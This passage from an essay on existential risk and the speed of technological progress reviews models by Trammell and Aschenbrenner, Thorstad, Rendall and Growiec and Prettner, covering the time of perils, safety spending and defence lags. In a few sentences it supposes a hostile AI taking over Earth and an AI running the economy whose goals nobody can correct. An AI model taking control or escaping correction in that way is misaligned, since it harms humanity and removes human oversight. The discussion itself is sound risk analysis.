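The first term is the state risk that builds up while society waits for the next invention, and the second is the danger of making it. Faster discovery reduces the first and increases the second.

| Pace | Survival if state risk is 0.1% a year | Survival if state risk is 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 62% | 13% |
| Half | 70% | 32% |
| Normal | 67% | 45% |
| Double | 52% | 43% |
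| No further inventions | 0% in the long run | 0% in the long run |

With the lower state risk, the safest pace is one invention about every 17 years, which is slower than normal. With the higher state risk, it is one about every eight years. If ζ were 1 or less, going faster would always reduce the total risk.

Any state risk makes stagnation fatal, so the safest growth rate is above zero. The stronger claim, that the safest rate may be high, depends on how large the state risk is compared with the danger of new inventions, and on the value of ζ. Someone who thinks that existing technologies are fairly safe and that haste is very dangerous can accept the whole argument and still want much slower progress. 2PM claims that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but in the first column of the table it is safer with a state risk of 0.1% a year, which is not an unusual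 assumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their abstract that a society growing more slowly than the safest rate can become both richer and safer by speeding up. Above that rate, speeding up further has to be worth the extra risk.

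## Whether the danger ever passes

Faster discovery can lower the total risk from living with dangerous technology only if the danger eventually passes. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, as in the earlier example, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and faster discovery can only change when it happens.

Faster progress might bring catastrophe sooner. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year now and will jump to 0.5% in 100 years and stay there. Humanity can then expect to last another 276 years on average. If progress doubles in speed, the higher rate arrives in 50 years and life expectancy falls to 239 years. If progress stops today, the rate stays at 0.1% and life expectancy is 1,000 years. Faster progress would help if the rate were going to fall instead. If it is 0.5% now and will drop to 0.1% in 100 years and stay there, doubling the pace raises life expectancy from 685 years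 to 823.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy even if society chooses its safety policy optimally. This happens in their model if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is below 1. The benefit of another 1% of consumption then grows as fast as the value of keeping civilisation alive, so society never finds it worthwhile to push the hazard rate to zero. With a γ of 0.5 and the other values from their main simulation, the hazard rate settles at 0.5% a year, giving a life expectancy of 200 years. A society that stopped advancing at the simulation's starting point, which represents 1949, would face a hazard rate of about 0.024% a year and could expect to last about 4,200 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favours a γ above 1, in which case the model's hazard rate falls towards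 zero.

Speed can therefore lower total risk only if humanity is living through a time of perils. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that people have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. They credit this criticism to the philosopher David Thorstad, who has examined the idea in the most detail.

### Thorstad's model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high existential risk often makes work to reduce it less valuable, although one might expect the opposite. He starts from what he calls existential risk pessimism, the view that the risk this century is very high, say 20%. He develops the argument in a later article, *High risk, low reward*.

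His simplest model comes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% every century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries at r. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If each century has value v, surviving this one is worth v/r, counting this century and any that follow. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv, which does not depend on r. If the risk is 20%, a cut of one-tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 2%, the same cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points,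 but survival is worth 50 centuries. Either way, the cut is worth a tenth of a century.

Cutting the risk by one-tenth may be harder when the risk is low, so Thorstad also compares cuts of equal absolute size. These are worth less when the starting risk is higher. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%.

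The result is much the same if later centuries are more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% a century, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Even a lasting reduction in risk is worth little if the risk is high. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

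Thorstad concludes that pessimists can consider safety work enormously valuable only if they expect the risk to fall soon. To show how soon, he assumes a risk of 20% a century for a limited period, followed by a much lower constant risk. The last three columns of the table show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

| Length of dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
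|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(In the text of both papers, Thorstad gives the value for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% as 160 centuries. His formula and his own table give 16.)

For the cut to be worth much, risk has to fall both early and steeply. If risk falls from 20% to 1% after two dangerous centuries, the cut is worth less than two centuries, so a twentyfold fall is not nearly enough. A long dangerous period also makes the cut worth little, even if perfect safety follows, because humanity will probably not survive to reach it. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to put great effort into reaching Monday if the danger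 lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad does not use the model to value speed, but it can be used that way. Suppose the dangerous period lasts four centuries at the normal pace, and doubling the pace shortens it to two without raising the risk per century. If the risk afterwards is 0.1% a century, the expected value of the future rises from 412 centuries to 641. If it is 1%, the value rises from 43 to 65. If the risk stays at 20%, the future is worth four centuries at either pace.

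Even a constant risk of 0.1% a century makes catastrophe certain eventually, though it takes 100,000 years on average. Speed therefore does not change the probability that a catastrophe ever happens in any of these examples. It can still greatly affect how long humanity lasts, so the case for speed does not require the hazard rate to fall to zero.

### Reasons to expect lasting safety

Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that the same reasoning suggests the risk will keep rising, because future technologies will probably be far more powerful. Someone who expects it to fall from 20% a century to 0.1% has to explain why. The last column of the table requires an even larger fall, which would leave no room for any danger from human activity, since Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone at about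 0.01% a century.

One possible explanation is protective technology. For example, societies might learn to spot a new disease and stop it before it spreads. Thorstad replies that protective inventions can be dangerous too. Stopping an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity would require a way to deflect it, but people who used that technology for mining or war could also send an asteroid towards Earth. Ord considers research on it a bad idea for this reason.

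Asteroids are an unusually favourable example for Thorstad because the natural danger is so small that even a slight chance of someone misusing deflection technology outweighs it. An engineered plague is a larger danger, and a filter that removes viruses from the air is hard to turn into a weapon. But good defences against known threats would not guarantee a defence against every later invention.

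Other writers expect humanity to become wiser. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could hope for less prejudice and better reasoning about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity with age. Thorstad thinks these arguments lack detail and tries to estimate how much particular virtues could achieve. A world government would consider the safety of 20 times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as the government of India or China. He thinks this could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to the government, but pessimists need a much larger effect. More patient institutions would also help, but he doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

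The calculation about unity is less decisive than it looks, because a government that cares 20 times as much about a danger might reduce it by much less than 20-fold, or might pass a law that removes it altogether. Countries can also leave a danger in place because they fail to cooperate, even though each would gain from ending it. A treaty might solve that problem without making anyone more virtuous. Thorstad accepts that several virtues together might be enough, but says nobody has made that argument in detail.

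Settlement beyond Earth would spread the risk across several worlds. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković considers it the only realistic route to long-term survival. Thorstad agrees that settlement would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but on Ord's estimates natural risks are such a small part of the total that removing them would hardly change it. A hostile AI system that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could people determined to spread a deadly virus. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but Thorstad thinks building them would take many millennia.

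How much settlements help depends on whether a single disaster could reach all of them. If five settlements each face a 20% risk of destruction every century and their disasters are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same century is 0.03%. But if there is a further 5% chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the total risk stays above 5% however many settlements people build. A settlement that needs supplies from Earth adds even less protection, since it would not last long after a catastrophe there.

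Advanced AI might provide a more complete solution. Bostrom has discussed a single power, possibly an AI system, that controls human civilisation and manages the other existential risks. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of both papers because it raises too many questions to cover there. In a forum post from August 2022, he limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. His objections therefore do not address the AI argument, which many people who expect a time of perils rely on.

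To end the time of perils, an AI would have to be benign and permanently keep its advantage over every competitor. If it turned out badly, it would be equally hard to remove, and being stuck with it could itself be an existential catastrophe. Society would also have to survive building the AI, and haste may make that more dangerous.

Another argument is that richer societies will buy enough safety to end the danger, but Thorstad doubts that they will spend so wisely. In the 2022 paper, he concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". In *High risk, low reward*, he calls it not well supported and the arguments for it inconclusive. The later verdict fits his evidence better, because he shows that several reasons for expecting safety are weak, not that the risk will stay high.

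### Why a constant hazard rate may mislead

Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, starts from Stern's estimate of a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible, but less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, which seems to him much too low. He thinks the mistake is to treat the yearly risk as known and constant.

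For one thing, the rate might be lower. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is right. If humanity survived 5,000 years, people could be 99% confident that the lower rate was correct.

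This makes a long future more likely, but it does not strengthen the case for faster discovery. The estimated hazard rate falls over time because survival is evidence that the world was safer all along. The actual rate, whichever of the two it is, stays the same, and inventing things faster does not reduce it.

Rendall also argues that a constant rate counts some dangers too many times. For example, it treats the danger from advanced AI as a state risk, when it may be a transition risk. A 10% risk faced once leaves a 90% chance of survival after ten centuries, while the same risk repeated every century leaves 35%. If AI accounts for much of today's risk, the hazard rate could fall steeply once the transition is over, even if people become no wiser. Advanced AI could also prove impossible to build, in which case the danger was never real. Thorstad's worry about future technology still applies,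 because later inventions could bring transitions of their own.

A time of perils of this kind could make cumulative risk finite without making faster discovery any safer, as in Jones's roulette. Faster discovery would then reduce risk only by shortening exposure to other dangers.

Rendall puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said the estimate was his subjective judgement, and that he was fairly confident 0.5% was too low. He cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give a very high or very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years.

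In Thorstad's model, even a 5% chance that the danger will pass makes reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 5% chance that it will fall to 0.01% per century after two centuries and a 95% chance that it will never fall. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about eight more centuries of human survival, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk is certain never to fall.

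The same doubt reduces the benefit of speed. In the earlier example of a world that might be doomed at any pace, if the chance of lasting safety is 5% instead of 50%, doubling the pace raises the chance of survival only from 3.6% to 4.3%.

### What evidence could help

Humanity's survival since 1945 is weak evidence about whether the danger will pass. If the risk of existential catastrophe were 0.01% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be about 99%, compared with 92% if the risk were 0.1% a year. These chances are too close for 81 years of survival to favour either rate by much, and if a catastrophe had happened, nobody would have been left to observe it.

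The record of natural disasters is much longer and more useful. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based their upper limit on natural risk partly on this record and partly on how long other mammal species typically survive. Their limit suggests that humanity could survive natural risks for a very long time, but we cannot learn from the record how a society copes with technology that no earlier society had.

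Nobody can confirm a hazard rate of one in a million a year by waiting to see what happens. Researchers can instead look at particular dangers and ask whether anything has ended them or could. For nuclear weapons, they could study whether crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 have become rarer and, if so, whether this is due to better safeguards or to luck. If better safeguards have clearly made them rarer, that would show that people can learn to live more safely with a dangerous technology, but not that they will learn quickly enough with the next one.

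Other evidence would bear on specific routes to safety. If an arms control treaty survived several changes of government and a serious conflict between its members, it would be easier to believe that institutions can last. A space settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth would strengthen the argument that settling space makes humanity safer. With AI, it would help to know whether the danger falls once people have learned to control one very capable system, or returns with each more capable one. If it keeps returning, learning to control the first system would not end the time of perils.

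## Whether richer societies buy enough safety

Thorstad doubts that richer societies will spend wisely enough on safety to end the time of perils. But in Jones's models people become less willing to risk their lives as they get richer, which suggests that they might also spend a growing share of their income on protection. The hazard rate could then rise while the world is still fairly poor and fall once it is rich enough to control its dangerous technologies. This pattern is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they are rich.

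### Two kinds of research

The first model of the curve came from Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a draft that became a working paper in 2020. In his model, some workers and scientists make and improve consumer goods, while others do the same for safety goods. *Book Review*, a summary of the working paper, gives carbon capture as an example of a safety technology for climate change. The hazard rate is

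$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, C_t^{\varepsilon} H_t^{-\beta},$$

where C is total consumption, H is the total quantity of safety goods, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the danger.

If the economy doubles in size without changing its mix of goods, the hazard rate is multiplied by $2^{\varepsilon-\beta}$. When ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if nobody changes priorities. When ε is somewhat larger, growth raises the hazard rate at first, but as society gets richer, it moves enough people into safety work to bring the rate down again. When ε is much larger, society can't move people fast enough, and catastrophe is certain. In the middle case, which Aschenbrenner concentrated on, the share of workers and scientists in the consumer sector shrinks towards zero, but consumption keeps growing because a rising population still adds researchers to that sector.

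Faster growth in this model comes from faster population growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report numerical estimates in which faster growth lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged.

### The planner's choice

The 2024 model leaves out the two research sectors and takes the growth of technology as given. The level of technology, A, is now also the most that society could consume. A planner decides what fraction x of this to consume, so that

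$$C_t = A_t x_t.$$

The rest, 1 − x, is what society gives up for safety. It includes spending on things like pandemic detection, and also the consumption that society loses by banning a dangerous but profitable process. The hazard rate is

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\alpha} x_t^{\beta}, \qquad \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > \alpha,\quad \beta > 1.$$

In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society consumes all it can, the hazard rate doubles. If society instead keeps consumption at the old level, x and the hazard rate both fall by half. As long as β exceeds α, society can always lower the hazard rate in this way without consuming less. When β exceeds 1, each further cut in consumption lowers the hazard rate by less than the one before.

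In this model, technology alone only makes the world more dangerous. If society never gave up any consumption for safety, the hazard rate would rise forever and catastrophe would be certain.

The planner wants to maximise wellbeing over time but gives the future less weight, at a discount rate ρ. Wellbeing from consumption is

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma},$$

or log C if γ is 1. A consumption level of 1 is the point at which life is no better than death. Once society is buying safety, the best choice satisfies

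$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v,$$

where v is the expected value of civilisation's future, after discounting. The left side is the gain in wellbeing from a small percentage increase in consumption. The right side is the expected loss from the danger that comes with it.

In a poor society, the left side is larger even when society gives up nothing, because consumption is scarce and so more valuable, the hazard rate is low, and the future is not yet worth very much. With the simulation's values, the benefit of the first small sacrifice for safety would have been only about 3% of the value of the consumption given up in 1949. It rises to about 45% by 2024 and reaches 100% in about 2049, when safety spending begins. Spending then keeps growing because technology keeps adding to the danger while extra consumption keeps losing value.

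Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it is unrealistic for society to sacrifice nothing for safety until the hazard rate peaks. They also try a version of their model in which the first small sacrifices are extremely effective. In that version, safety spending starts early and rises gradually while the danger is still growing, which is closer to what happened over the past century, but the long-run pattern is the same.

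### Why γ has to exceed 1

Rearranging the planner's condition gives the hazard rate that society will choose to live with:

$$\delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}.$$

The hazard rate can fall only if the value of extra consumption falls relative to the value of the future. Whether that happens depends on γ.

| γ | Value of another 1% of consumption as society gets richer | Value of the future | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
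|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows | Grows at the same rate | Settles at a constant level | None |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Grows steadily with time | Falls in proportion to 1/t | None |
| Above 1 | Shrinks towards zero | Approaches a ceiling | Shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each year | Above zero |

With a γ of 1.5, each doubling of consumption reduces the value of a further 1% increase by 29%. Wellbeing has an upper limit, so the value of the future does too. A very rich society gains almost nothing by consuming more, but a catastrophe would still destroy all its future wellbeing, so it keeps buying safety until the hazard rate is close to zero. This does not require special concern for distant generations. At a discount rate of 2%, the planner gives wellbeing a century from now only about 14% of the weight of wellbeing today.

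Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies to support a γ above 1 and describe estimates of up to 2 as standard. But these studies measure individuals' decisions about things like saving and work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use similar values and warn that nobody knows how such decisions relate to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

A γ above 1 also weakens the ordinary case for growth. Growiec and Prettner ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner should accept in return for an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable chance is about 45% if γ is 1 but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. (They write 0.0028% in the text, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) So someone who relies on a high γ to show that rich societies will buy safety can't also claim that the extra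 consumption from much faster growth would be worth a large risk.

### The simulation

The main simulation assumes that technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2% and γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the remaining values so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. With these values, the model gives the following path.

| Year | Share of possible consumption given up | Consumption compared with 2024 | Hazard rate per year |
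|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0% | 0.2 times | 0.02% |
| 2024 | 0% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 0% | 1.7 times | 0.18% |
| 2149 | 71% | 3.5 times | 0.11% |
| 2249 | 92% | 7.6 times | 0.07% |
| 2349 | 97% | 17 times | 0.04% |

The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%, which corresponds to an X of 0.43. The time of perils lasts for centuries. The hazard rate does not return to its 2024 level until 2149, and more than half of the total risk comes after that. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

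By 2149, society in this world also gives up most of what it could consume for safety, though people still live better than they do today because technology has advanced so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against using their argument to oppose regulation, because growth makes the world safer in their model mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

The results are less extreme with a different hazard function. In one version, society adds independent safeguards to each risky activity, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Society can then achieve the same reduction in risk by giving up less consumption. With the same values for growth and γ, the hazard rate eventually falls by 1% a year, and the share that society consumes shrinks much more slowly.

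### A ten-year leap

The ten-year jump in technology described earlier lowers total risk because society skips the next ten years of the simulation. X falls by the risk that society would have faced in those years:

$$\Delta X = -0.001\int_0^{10} e^{0.02t}\,dt = -0.05\,(e^{0.2}-1) \approx -0.011.$$

The chance of survival is multiplied by $e^{0.011}$, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65% to 65.7%.

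A gain of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of survival is small for a decade of extra progress in every field at once. The leap removes less than 3% of the total risk because it skips ten fairly safe years and leaves the more dangerous decades after 2034 unchanged. If better safeguards cut the hazard rate by a tenth at every future date, the chance of survival would rise to about 68%, a gain roughly four times as large. If existential catastrophe would be an enormous loss, 0.7 percentage points still matters a great deal. But even if the model is right, a speed-up that slightly weakened safeguards could easily do more harm than good.

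Once society is buying safety, even a temporary burst of technology reduces risk. A 22% burst before 2049 would raise the hazard rate by 22%, because society would still give up nothing for safety. After 2049, the same burst would lower the hazard rate by about 4%, because society would respond to its extra wealth by giving up a larger share of it for safety.

Some forms of growth are too slow to bring lasting safety. If technology eventually grew in proportion to time raised to a fixed power, that power would have to exceed 5, with the simulation's values, for safety to last. If technology rose by the same amount every year, catastrophe would be certain.

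A planner who discounts the future less will buy more safety, as a richer one will. Late in the simulation, making society permanently 10% richer reduces the hazard rate by about 2%, while cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1.8% reduces it by about 8%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that extra wealth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

### How expected growth lowers the hazard today

Expected growth can make people safer before anyone is richer. If a society learns that its economy will grow faster from next year, its future becomes more valuable, so the planner has more reason to protect it and the hazard rate falls immediately.

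In the simulation, once society is spending on safety, a 10% rise in the value of the future reduces the hazard rate by about 7%. But when γ is above 1, the value of the future has a ceiling, and it has already reached about 73% of that ceiling when safety spending starts in 2049. Even the prospect of unlimited wealth would therefore lower the hazard rate at that point by no more than about a fifth. Before safety spending starts, a small improvement in growth prospects has no effect on the hazard rate.

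This effect also requires people to believe the forecast and expect to share in the benefits. A government that expected a rival to gain most from faster growth might have less reason for restraint.

### Evidence from health, energy and pandemics

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the phrase "pivot to safety" for a rich society's decision to accept slower growth in return for a better chance of survival. As evidence, it cites Jones's finding that health care now takes up a much larger share of spending, and suggests the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be another example. It concludes that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. This is consistent with the Kuznets curve, because a society can value safety more as it gets richer and still become safe sooner by growing faster.

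Aschenbrenner argues that Americans gave up more during Covid than during the 1918 influenza pandemic because they were richer and valued their lives more highly. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, he points out that American restrictions in the earlier pandemic were milder and lasted only about a month on average. The 1918 influenza was arguably deadlier than Covid and killed younger people. But many more people could work from home in 2020, and the United States was at war for much of 1918, so wealth was not the only difference.

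Health spending is weak evidence about spending to reduce existential risk because most of the benefit goes to the person who receives the care. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it. Patients can also see illness around them and learn which treatments work, but nobody has seen an existential catastrophe. Research on alternative energy is a closer comparison, since a stable climate also benefits people who don't pay for it.

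Direct spending on existential safety has grown, but from almost nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the historian Thomas Moynihan's argument that 300 years ago hardly anyone had the idea that humans could cause their own extinction. Ord estimates that as of 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.00014% of global consumption, specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of what matters in their model, because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and projects that also guard against smaller disasters, such as general disease control. Compliance costs might make up much of the true total, but it would be hard to tell how much of them reduces existential risk.

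### Whether safety is for sale

Thorstad criticised the 2020 model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe the 2024 model is robust to his criticism. In the 2020 model, the danger comes from producing consumer goods. A commenter on the original draft objected that some technologies may be dangerous as soon as people know how to make them, no matter how few they make. In the 2024 model, the hazard rate can rise with technology itself, which fits engineered pathogens and AI better.

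The new model still assumes that society can control the danger by giving up consumption. If β is no greater than α, advancing technology adds danger at least as fast as society can remove it without lowering its standard of living. Catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero, and the speed of growth does not affect whether it happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that their conclusions hold for a wide range of other hazard functions, but these must also allow society to become safe without consumption falling towards zero. They offer no historical evidence that this will always be possible.

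A rich country can buy protection from some dangers, for example by monitoring wastewater for new diseases and filtering the air in its buildings. It is harder to say how much consumption a society would have to give up to be safe from an AI system that nobody knows how to control. One reader of *Book Review* argued that safety is not a commodity, because people can be safe only if everyone avoids doing dangerous things. The 2024 model partly accounts for this because its planner can ban a technology as well as pay for protection, though a ban works only if someone can enforce it everywhere.

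The 2024 model is too pessimistic in assuming that new technology never reduces danger by itself. According to the abstract of the paper's December 2025 version, technology can lower risk indirectly through a growing willingness to pay for safety and through "technological solutions" that protect people directly.

### Dangers that nobody corrects

The planner in the 2024 model always knows the hazard rate. Growiec and Prettner consider a future where this knowledge could come too late. An AI system has taken over the economy and pursues human consumption, but its goals were fixed before anyone realised that growth had dangerous side effects, which might include pollutants that build up unnoticed or a gradual loss of human purpose. The system spends nothing on safety, so the Kuznets curve never turns down.

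In one version, the hazard rate is ε times the logarithm of consumption, where ε sets the scale of the danger. The hazard rate then rises by the same small amount each year, even though consumption grows exponentially. Extinction is still certain, and if consumption starts at 1, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}},$$

where g is the growth rate of consumption. If ε is 0.001 and the economy grows by 5% a year, this is 177 years. If it grows by 20%, it is 89 years. Faster growth doesn't change the probability of extinction, which is already 100%, but it makes extinction come sooner.

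If people could still correct the system's goals, Growiec and Prettner would expect it to buy safety much as Aschenbrenner's society does. Their example shows that wealth is no use against a danger that nobody notices or can correct, not that wealth fails to produce safety in general. Such a danger could also arise without AI.

### How far actual policy is from optimal

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend much less on preventing catastrophes than they should, even by conventional economic standards that give little weight to the far future. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This would cut the risk by more than 5%, for about 0.06% of world consumption over the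 period.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate from the estimate that β is about 87, compared with 2 in their simulation. They treat this only as evidence that β is above 1, but it also affects when safety spending should start. With a β of 87 and the simulation's other values, the planner would already be giving up about 3.5% of society's consumption rather than waiting until 2049, and this would cut the hazard rate by about 95%. This assumes that later spending follows the same formula as the first $400 billion, which the estimate cannot establish. The simulation therefore doesn't show that spending almost nothing is the right policy today. If Shulman and Thornley are roughly right, governments are not buying cheap protection that they could afford now.

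Faster growth can reduce total risk even in a society that always undervalues safety. Such a society will start buying safety too late, but if it buys more as it gets richer, faster growth makes it start sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit. One such failure would be safety policy that improves with time instead of wealth, which could happen if institutions are slow.

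### When countries leave safety to each other

Free-riding between countries is a likely reason for governments to spend too little on safety. A country that gives up consumption to reduce a global danger pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to foreigners. If the simulation's world consisted of 20 equal countries, and each counted only the harm to its own people, each would give the danger one-twentieth of the weight that a global planner would.

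| | One global planner | Twenty separate countries |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which safety spending starts | About 2049 | About 2158 |
| Highest hazard rate | 0.18% a year | 1.6% a year |
| Chance of surviving from 2024 | 65% | 2% |
| Gain in survival from a ten-year leap today | 0.7 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |

When countries don't act together, the Kuznets curve still holds and faster growth still helps, but the world probably won't survive long enough to benefit, so the leap is worth very little. Acting together would raise the chance of survival by about 63 percentage points. The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because real countries differ in size and the largest would have more reason to act alone than the countries in the example do.

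*Existential Risk and Economic Growth* leaves out rivalry between countries, which could make the risk worse. In a comment quoted in discussion of the paper, Shulman argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". If that is right, getting richer would not make them more cautious. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that even if the United States stopped its own companies from racing to develop AI, the solution would fail if China and others did not cooperate.

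Shulman also uses Covid as evidence against the model. He argues, as *Book Review* reports, that a world able to act collectively would have invested enough in surveillance and protective equipment after SARS, an earlier coronavirus, to stop Covid at the start. The pandemic therefore supports both sides. People in rich countries gave up a great deal once they were in danger themselves, but their governments had not paid for much cheaper protection in advance, and only protection bought in advance would help against an existential catastrophe.

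## What does not speed up: defence and governance lags

Safety takes time as well as money. After a dangerous capability arrives, people need time to develop a working protection (the defence lag) and to put effective rules in place (the governance lag). If both lags shrink in proportion as invention speeds up, the acceleration is uniform and lowers the total risk from living with dangerous technology. If the lags stay as long as before, the effect depends on whether people can work on many protections at once. Total risk can stay the same if they can, and rise steeply if they can't.

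### Protection that keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own main result. Suppose the hazard rate at time t is

$$\delta_t = (1+t)^k\,(1+t)^{-2}.$$

The first factor is the level of technology, which in this example only adds danger. A higher k means faster progress. The second factor represents policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes, on a schedule that has nothing to do with technology. If k is below 1, cumulative risk is

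$$X = \int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt = \frac{1}{1-k},$$

and if k is 1 or more, it is infinite. With a k of 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. With a k of 1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A milder acceleration also does harm, since a k of 0.75 doubles X to 4 and leaves a 2% chance of survival.

The hazard rate falls over time in all of these worlds. If t is measured in centuries, the rate starts at 1% a year, and after three centuries it has fallen to about 0.13% if k is 0.5 and 0.5% if k is 1.5. People in the faster world would see the danger shrink with every generation, but too slowly to prevent a catastrophe.

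The harm comes entirely from leaving protection on its old schedule. With a k of 1.5, technology reaches in one century the level it would otherwise have reached in seven. If protection moved forward just as far, the faster world would be by far the safest of the three.

| World | Hazard rate | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology (k = 0.5) | $(1+t)^{-1.5}$ | 2 | 14% |
| Fast technology (k = 1.5), protection on its old schedule | $(1+t)^{-0.5}$ | Infinite | 0% |
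| Fast technology, protection equally fast | $(1+t)^{-4.5}$ | 0.29 | 75% |

Here, a lasting, one-off 22% jump in technology in the slow world raises the hazard rate by 22% at every date, because society still has to wait just as long for each improvement in safety. X therefore rises from 2 to 2.44. This also reverses the earlier result, where the hazard rate depended only on technology and a lasting jump let society skip some dangerous years.

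In this extreme example, no protection responds to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the opposite extreme, in which a planner adjusts safety policy optimally as technology advances. Real protections fall in between. Developing a new vaccine depends heavily on the state of science, while trust between rival governments may depend mostly on how many years they have spent inspecting each other's weapons.

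### A queue of dangerous inventions

This example uses hypothetical numbers to show how a lag can matter when inventions arrive one after another. Ten dangerous inventions arrive ten years apart. Each adds 0.3% a year to the hazard rate until a defence is ready ten years later. Ten inventions, each undefended for ten years, make 100 invention-years of exposure. X is therefore 100 × 0.003 = 0.30, and the chance of survival is 74%.

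Now suppose the inventions arrive every five years instead.

| Pace of invention | How society builds defences | Invention-years | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ten years each | 100 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Double | Ten years each, several at once | 100 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Double | Five years each | 50 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Double | Ten years each, one at a time | 325 | 0.975 | 38% |
| Double | Eight years each, one at a time | 215 | 0.645 | 52% |

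If each defence still takes ten years but separate teams work on them, two inventions are usually undefended at the same time. The whole dangerous period lasts 55 years instead of 100, however, and the total exposure is unchanged. A fixed lag therefore cancels the benefit of speed without making speed harmful. (This assumes that the dangers simply add up. If two undefended inventions are worse together than separately, the faster pace is somewhat more dangerous.)

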